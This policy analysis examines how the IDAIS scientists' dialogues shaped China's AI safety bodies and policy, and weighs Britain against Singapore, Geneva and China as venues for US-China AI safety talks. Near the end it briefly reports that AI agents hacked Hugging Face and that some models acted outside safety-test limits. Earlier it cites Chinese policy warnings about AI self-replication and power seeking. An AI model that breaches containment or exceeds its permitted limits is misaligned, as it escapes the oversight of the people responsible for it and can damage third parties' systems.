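The founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to AISI, is the strongest candidate for an effect of the talks in China. Singer and colleagues, who traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, date its launch to February 2025, at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but may have confused it with the publication date of Singer and colleagues' paper, which it cites. February is better supported because there was a public launch. The name appeared as early as September 2024, when Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United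 Nations mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the association's Chinese name.

The association overlaps heavily with IDAIS. Singer and colleagues name four notable people behind it: Andrew Yao, who convened the dialogues; Xue Lan and Zeng, who signed their statements; and Fu Ying, who joined them in Shanghai. Three organisations that have co-hosted IDAIS meetings were also involved. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the association's launch with Xue Lan's institute, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are members. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

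The idea of a Chinese safety institute may have spread at a Beijing Academy conference in June 2024, where Max Tegmark raised it and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. Tegmark had signed the Ditchley statement, and the academy had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue three months earlier, but the panel was not part of IDAIS.

The idea, though, came from governments. China followed the model of the two institutes that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley, whereas the Ditchley scientists had wanted a global network of research and governance institutions. Singer and colleagues treat Bletchley as the association's international starting point. They list the Ditchley statement among several earlier steps, along with a sentence on extinction risk that Chinese and Western experts signed in May 2023. Oliver Guest, one of Singer's two co-authors, also wrote the manual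 on safety dialogues with Fynn Heide, who now runs IDAIS. He had some reason to give the dialogues credit, which makes the small role they have in his paper with Singer more convincing.

China might well have created the association without either British meeting. Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by February 2025, and Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in those international conversations. The same people would have been the natural choice to run it. Yao and Zeng were worried about AI before they went to Ditchley, and that worry probably led them to both the dialogues and the association.

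The association's activities are also a reason not to overstate its importance. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it represented China abroad and advised the government. Some of its members tested models, but it showed no sign of doing so itself. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at China's main AI conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. Such events help spread the scientists' concerns among Chinese officials and companies, but they don't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

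### Loss of control in Chinese policy

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Six months earlier, the scientists had met in Beijing and called for a ban on unapproved self-replication and power seeking. Of China's official texts, the framework most closely matches a statement from the dialogues, because it names the same specific dangers as well as expressing a general wish for control. The second edition, published a year later, kept the concern about loss of control.

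The match does not prove that the talks influenced the framework. Self-replication and power seeking are standard examples in Western writing on AI risk, which Chinese researchers read. Loss of control was also an official concern before the dialogues. In 2021 an advisory committee attached to China's science ministry and chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xue therefore had access to officials years before he joined IDAIS. The framework is also guidance, with no penalties for companies that ignore it.

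Another framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, is closer to the scientists' plan. It sets red lines for the most capable models, with yellow lines below them as early warnings, the same arrangement the Venice scientists had used ten months earlier. The laboratory also co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue that month, but it could have borrowed the idea from Western companies, which had already published similar warning levels for their own models. Developers can choose whether to adopt the plan.

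By July 2026 the concern had reached Xi, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted by MIRI. The Carnegie Endowment had noted the shift two years earlier, finding that until about 2023 outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks. The dialogues helped end that uncertainty by producing signed statements by eminent Chinese scientists when there were few others. Their influence on what Western experts knew about China is easier to show than any influence on Chinese policy. Xi was also speaking soon after Mythos, and AI agents that break into computers could have worried him without the scientists' influence.

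### The case against

Sceptics can point out that people who already feared AI organised the dialogues and mostly invited others who felt the same. The organisers can reply that the talks' influence depends on who those people are. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Beijing signatories included the chief executives of Zhipu and the AI security company RealAI, as well as Edward Tian, the chairman of the software company AsiaInfo. But even sympathetic chief executives have competitors, and these ones gave up nothing by signing.

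A second complaint is that wording such as "unduly" and "state-level" is too broad. Some people close to the governments think broad language is useful. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement between Trump and Xi might be almost impossible, but that they needed only to create political space by acknowledging a risk to both countries (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Xiao disagrees with the organisers about how ambitious to be. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which their interests overlap. She has been in these conversations for years, and the evidence of 2026 supports her view, since the incident channel is narrow.

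The statements are also not binding. Supporters of Track II accept this and say the point is to have ideas ready when governments want them. Hass argued that such dialogues progress unevenly, with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. That is plausible, but people could make the same argument for a dialogue that never achieved anything.

The most serious objection is that the AI race has not slowed. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through "malicious campaigns". Beijing called the charge groundless. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as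 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel would do little to change the competition and that it left out the private companies that build the models.

Even the channel may not work when someone needs it. Lim and Kok recalled that after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

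The defenders' best reply is that competition and safety agreements can coexist, as they did in the Cold War. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions would hold whatever happened in the contest over AI. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, thought the incident channel could work because it required both sides to admit shared weaknesses, not to trust each other. This is a fair defence of narrow agreements about accidents but a poor one of the Ditchley programme. The governments have so far agreed only to measures that slow nobody, whereas the programme's compulsory proof of safety, taken seriously, would have slowed the leading companies.

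## Is Britain a better place for these talks than Singapore, Geneva or China?

Britain is a good place for experts to draft proposals and work on technical problems, but a poor one for reaching decision-makers. China has given the scientists much better access to officials, and Singapore has brought in many more of the companies that build AI. Guest and colleagues suggested Singapore and Switzerland as neutral ground in their manual for organisers. The scientists have met five times, but never in either country, although Heide, who co-wrote the manual, helped organise every meeting.

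### The venues compared

The host country has to admit scientists from both sides and be acceptable to both governments. It also helps if the scientists can meet people with power, if the country has its own experts, and if someone there continues the work after the talks.

| | Britain | Singapore | Geneva | Beijing and Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has taken part | Chinese and American scientists, 2023 and 2026 | Researchers from the main American and Chinese developers | Diplomats from UN member states; company staff in private talks, 2023 | Chinese and American scientists, 2024 and 2025 |
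| Trust of both governments | Close American ally, in frequent security disputes with China | Works with both, but joined the testing group that left China out | China wants AI rules made at the UN; the US sent a senior adviser | Easy for Beijing, hard for Washington |
| Access to decision-makers | No recorded session with British officials | Local officials run the event; regulators from other countries contribute | Almost every government, mostly at diplomatic level | Senior Chinese officials, including a Politburo member |
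| Local expertise | AISI, Oxford, Cambridge, Google DeepMind | Its own safety institute and universities | Diplomacy, mediation and technical standards | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, leading developers |
| Follow-up | Secretariat of the International AI Safety Report; Oxford researchers | Government secretariat that has already revised the first text | UN bodies, though the UN dialogue has only one more session | CnAISDA and Concordia AI |

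Entry is the hardest of these to judge from outside. Chinese scientists came to both British meetings. In 2025 Oxford also hosted Chinese legal scholars, who discussed AI regulation with British, European and American colleagues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). But guest lists don't show whether the Home Office refused anyone a visa or whether employers told anyone not to go.

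### Singapore: more companies, milder requests

Singapore's government held its first scientific exchange on AI safety in April 2025. More than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them. Officials from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for the exchange, described the results in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. A second exchange followed on 18–19 May 2026, a month after the London dialogue, and led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

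The 2026 text has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. None of the first four IDAIS statements had signatories from nearly as wide a range of companies. The Shanghai statement had one signatory employed by a leading Western developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

The companies came to Singapore partly because they had to agree to less. The writers call their text "not a policy document" and argue that agreeing on where research should go does little harm to anyone's competitive position. The Singapore and London texts cover many of the same subjects, including screening DNA orders, filtering dangerous biology out of training data and measuring how much AI helps attackers. But the scientists in London wanted a legal compact that could delay a model's release, while the contributors in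 Singapore wanted better tests. A company researcher can probably support better tests without consulting the legal department, but it is much harder to sign a demand that governments delay the employer's next model.

The Singapore agenda is also wider. It covers images of child abuse, chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and the reliability of AI agents in business, so extreme risks get a smaller share of the time. It acknowledges that research won't be enough, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This supports the sort of demands the scientists make at IDAIS.

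Many of the same people take part in the Singapore and IDAIS talks. At least eight of the fourteen members of Singapore's steering committee have signed an IDAIS statement, including all four Ditchley conveners. IMDA supplied four of Singapore's seven secretariat staff, Concordia AI two and the Future of Life Institute one, so Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, helps to run the process. One of its two staff members there, Kwan Yee Ng, also works on the International AI Safety Report.

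The contributor list also shows the clearest public link between AISI and Chinese organisations that test AI. It names Kat Lyness of AISI, a British government employee, alongside Chinese state-backed researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belongs to CnAISDA. Contributors take part as individuals, and these may never have spoken to each other, but they worked on the same technical document through Singapore.

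Singapore isn't perfectly neutral, since it belongs to the testing group that left China out. It also hasn't brought in the US government, which has no employees on the 2026 list.

### Geneva: every government at once

Geneva is the best place to gather governments. On 6–7 July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there. It was the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states together, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States took part only at working level. Its speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

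Extreme risks have to compete for attention in a forum that size. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some participants in a Brookings discussion of the summer's meetings thought the Geneva talks had stayed abstract. The dialogue's mandate covers one more session, in New York.

Geneva also has a long tradition of private talks. It hosted the Shaikh Group's company talks and the official US–China round in 2024. On the day the UN dialogue opened, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy launched a report proposing a global compact on extreme AI risks, modelled on successes such as the Red Cross and the landmine ban (GCSP, *The essential convergence*, 2026). That subject is very close to the scientists' own, but Geneva offers them more expertise in writing treaties than in testing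 AI models.

### Did the British meetings match the access in China?

As far as the public record shows, the scientists did not meet senior officials or policymakers at the talks in Britain. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes sessions with senior officials in China and policymakers in Venice, but none at Ditchley. Tsinghua University mentions none in London. No British meeting comparable to Hinton's with the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai is publicly known.

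This matters less than it might seem, because British ministers control little of the technology. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries, including Britain. Even a British technology secretary who fully agreed with the scientists' statement could do very little about most frontier models.

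The access gained by meeting in China comes with a political drawback. The Shanghai dialogue ended the day before the city's annual AI conference, which the Chinese government uses to promote its own plans for governing AI. In 2026 the main one was a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to create it, and participants in the Brookings discussion described it as more about optics than clear commitments. Foreign scientists who arrive in Shanghai that week lend the project some prestige, whether or not they mean to.

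The biggest gap is in contact between Chinese scientists and American officials, and holding the dialogue in London doesn't close it. A meeting in Beijing lets Chinese officials hear directly from foreigners, as well as from the Chinese scientists who can already brief them at home. The American equivalent would be officials hearing directly from Chinese scientists, but no IDAIS meeting has taken place in the United States. Xue Lan spoke at a public event on existential risk from AI on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), but the host was Senator Bernie Sanders, who has no say in the Trump administration's policy.

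### The case for Britain

Britain's strongest asset is AISI. It has roughly 100 employees, including former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff measure the hacking ability of AI models, so scientists at the talks could ask them whether a proposed threshold for that ability would work in practice.

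The International AI Safety Report gives Britain a process in which Chinese scientists and a Chinese government nominee already take part. Bengio and colleagues list the Royal Society, the venue for the London dialogue, among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. Britain also has universities with the right specialists and several institutions with long experience of private diplomacy, including Ditchley and Chatham House.

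There is also a political argument. Britain and China disagree about a great deal, but *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between them. An opinion article, *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (Liu, 2026), argued that the two countries' combined strengths could advance an age of AI "defined by safety, inclusion and prosperity". That agenda is much broader than extreme risks and resembles the Chinese accounts of the official talks.

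But specialists based in Britain can take part in talks held elsewhere. Sören Mindermann, a Cambridge researcher, was one of three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and several people from Oxford contributed. Their expertise is a reason to invite them, but only a weak reason to meet in Britain. Nobody has to come to Britain to review the safety report either.

### The case against

AISI makes Britain attractive to Western experts but gives Chinese experts a reason to be careful. Some of its staff come from British intelligence agencies. The government also planned for it to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and "the national security community", according to a text on the UK Parliament website. A Chinese scientist who tells an AISI tester how a Chinese model fails might reasonably assume that British intelligence will hear about it.

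AISI's formal partnerships are another obstacle. In May 2026 it agreed to share information on frontier AI capabilities with its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, and it has a similar arrangement with Canada. Ditchley's Anglo-American ties are a similar obstacle. In the press release for the first dialogue, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the foundation described its work as "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances".

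Relations between the two governments have also stayed tense. In the latest dispute, in November, the Chinese foreign ministry complained about the NCSC's forecast of Chinese hacking. Another could break out just before a meeting, a risk that is lower in Singapore and Geneva.

None of this has stopped senior Chinese scientists from coming. AISI was not one of the hosts in 2023 or 2026, and Chinese academics find it easier to deal with a private non-profit or a university than with a government body. AISI's ties to American companies may worry Chinese guests, but they also give it more to tell those guests.

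Britain's other weakness is its size. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) argues that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, while middle powers struggle to close a widening gap in AI capacity. A British host can't offer either side much in return for a concession. This matters little in private talks between scientists, where nobody can make concessions anyway, but it would matter a great deal if the talks turned into negotiations.

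### Which tasks suit a British venue now?

In an interview published three weeks before the London dialogue, SAIF researcher Saad Siddiqui said that AI safety summits had lost momentum as their focus moved from safety to "action and impact" (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Interview with Saad Siddiqui*, 2026). Siddiqui was giving personal opinions, but SAIF runs the scientists' talks, so a preference for small meetings over big summits is not surprising.

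The Paris summit of February 2025 supports that view. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that organisations presented their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Another large summit like the one at Bletchley would probably do little for the scientists' agenda.

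Siddiqui thought the most promising subject was verification, meaning ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. The United States and China trust each other so little that any deal on advanced AI would depend on it, and Siddiqui believed the two could work on the methods together at fairly low risk.

Verification suits Britain better than any other task, because the work is research and doesn't need ministers to take part. Ben Harack of the Oxford initiative led a report on how countries could verify each of several possible international agreements. The subject also needs a new forum, because the scientists left it out of the London statement.

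Britain can host the design work but not the real trial, because most of the data centres that inspectors would need to check are in the United States and China. Beijing may also suspect that an inspection method designed by an American ally is a way to spy, which is a good reason for Chinese engineers to help design it. Siddiqui's claim of "low risk" is more convincing for work on paper than for equipment installed in a rival's data centre.

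Siddiqui also wanted countries to do more joint testing, including in groups with Singapore, China and Britain. Comparing ways to confine a model would be a good place for British and Chinese testers to start, because Chinese and Western developers have both had trouble with containment. Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, models from Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot have also acted outside the limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

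Singapore looks like the better host for that. Its government has already organised an exercise in which people from China and several other Asian countries tested how well AI models handled the region's languages and values. The subject was much less sensitive than hacking or pathogens, but the practical arrangements exist. AISI could contribute its methods and send people.

For harder political questions, Siddiqui preferred small, narrowly focused meetings between two or a few countries. Ditchley Park, a country house, is very well suited to these. The Chatham House researchers think coordination is close to impossible at present and that governments should prepare for what to do after an AI-driven crisis. A dozen people at Ditchley could usefully draft a plan for the first week, including who calls whom, what each side would need to know about the other's models, and which systems to switch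 off. The meeting would need very little money, and no government would have to endorse it in advance.

Britain will also have an unusual chance to fix its weakness on access when it chairs the G20 in 2027. If the scientists met there shortly before a G20 meeting, American and Chinese officials would already be coming to Britain. The difficulty is that it would normally be China's turn to host the next dialogue.
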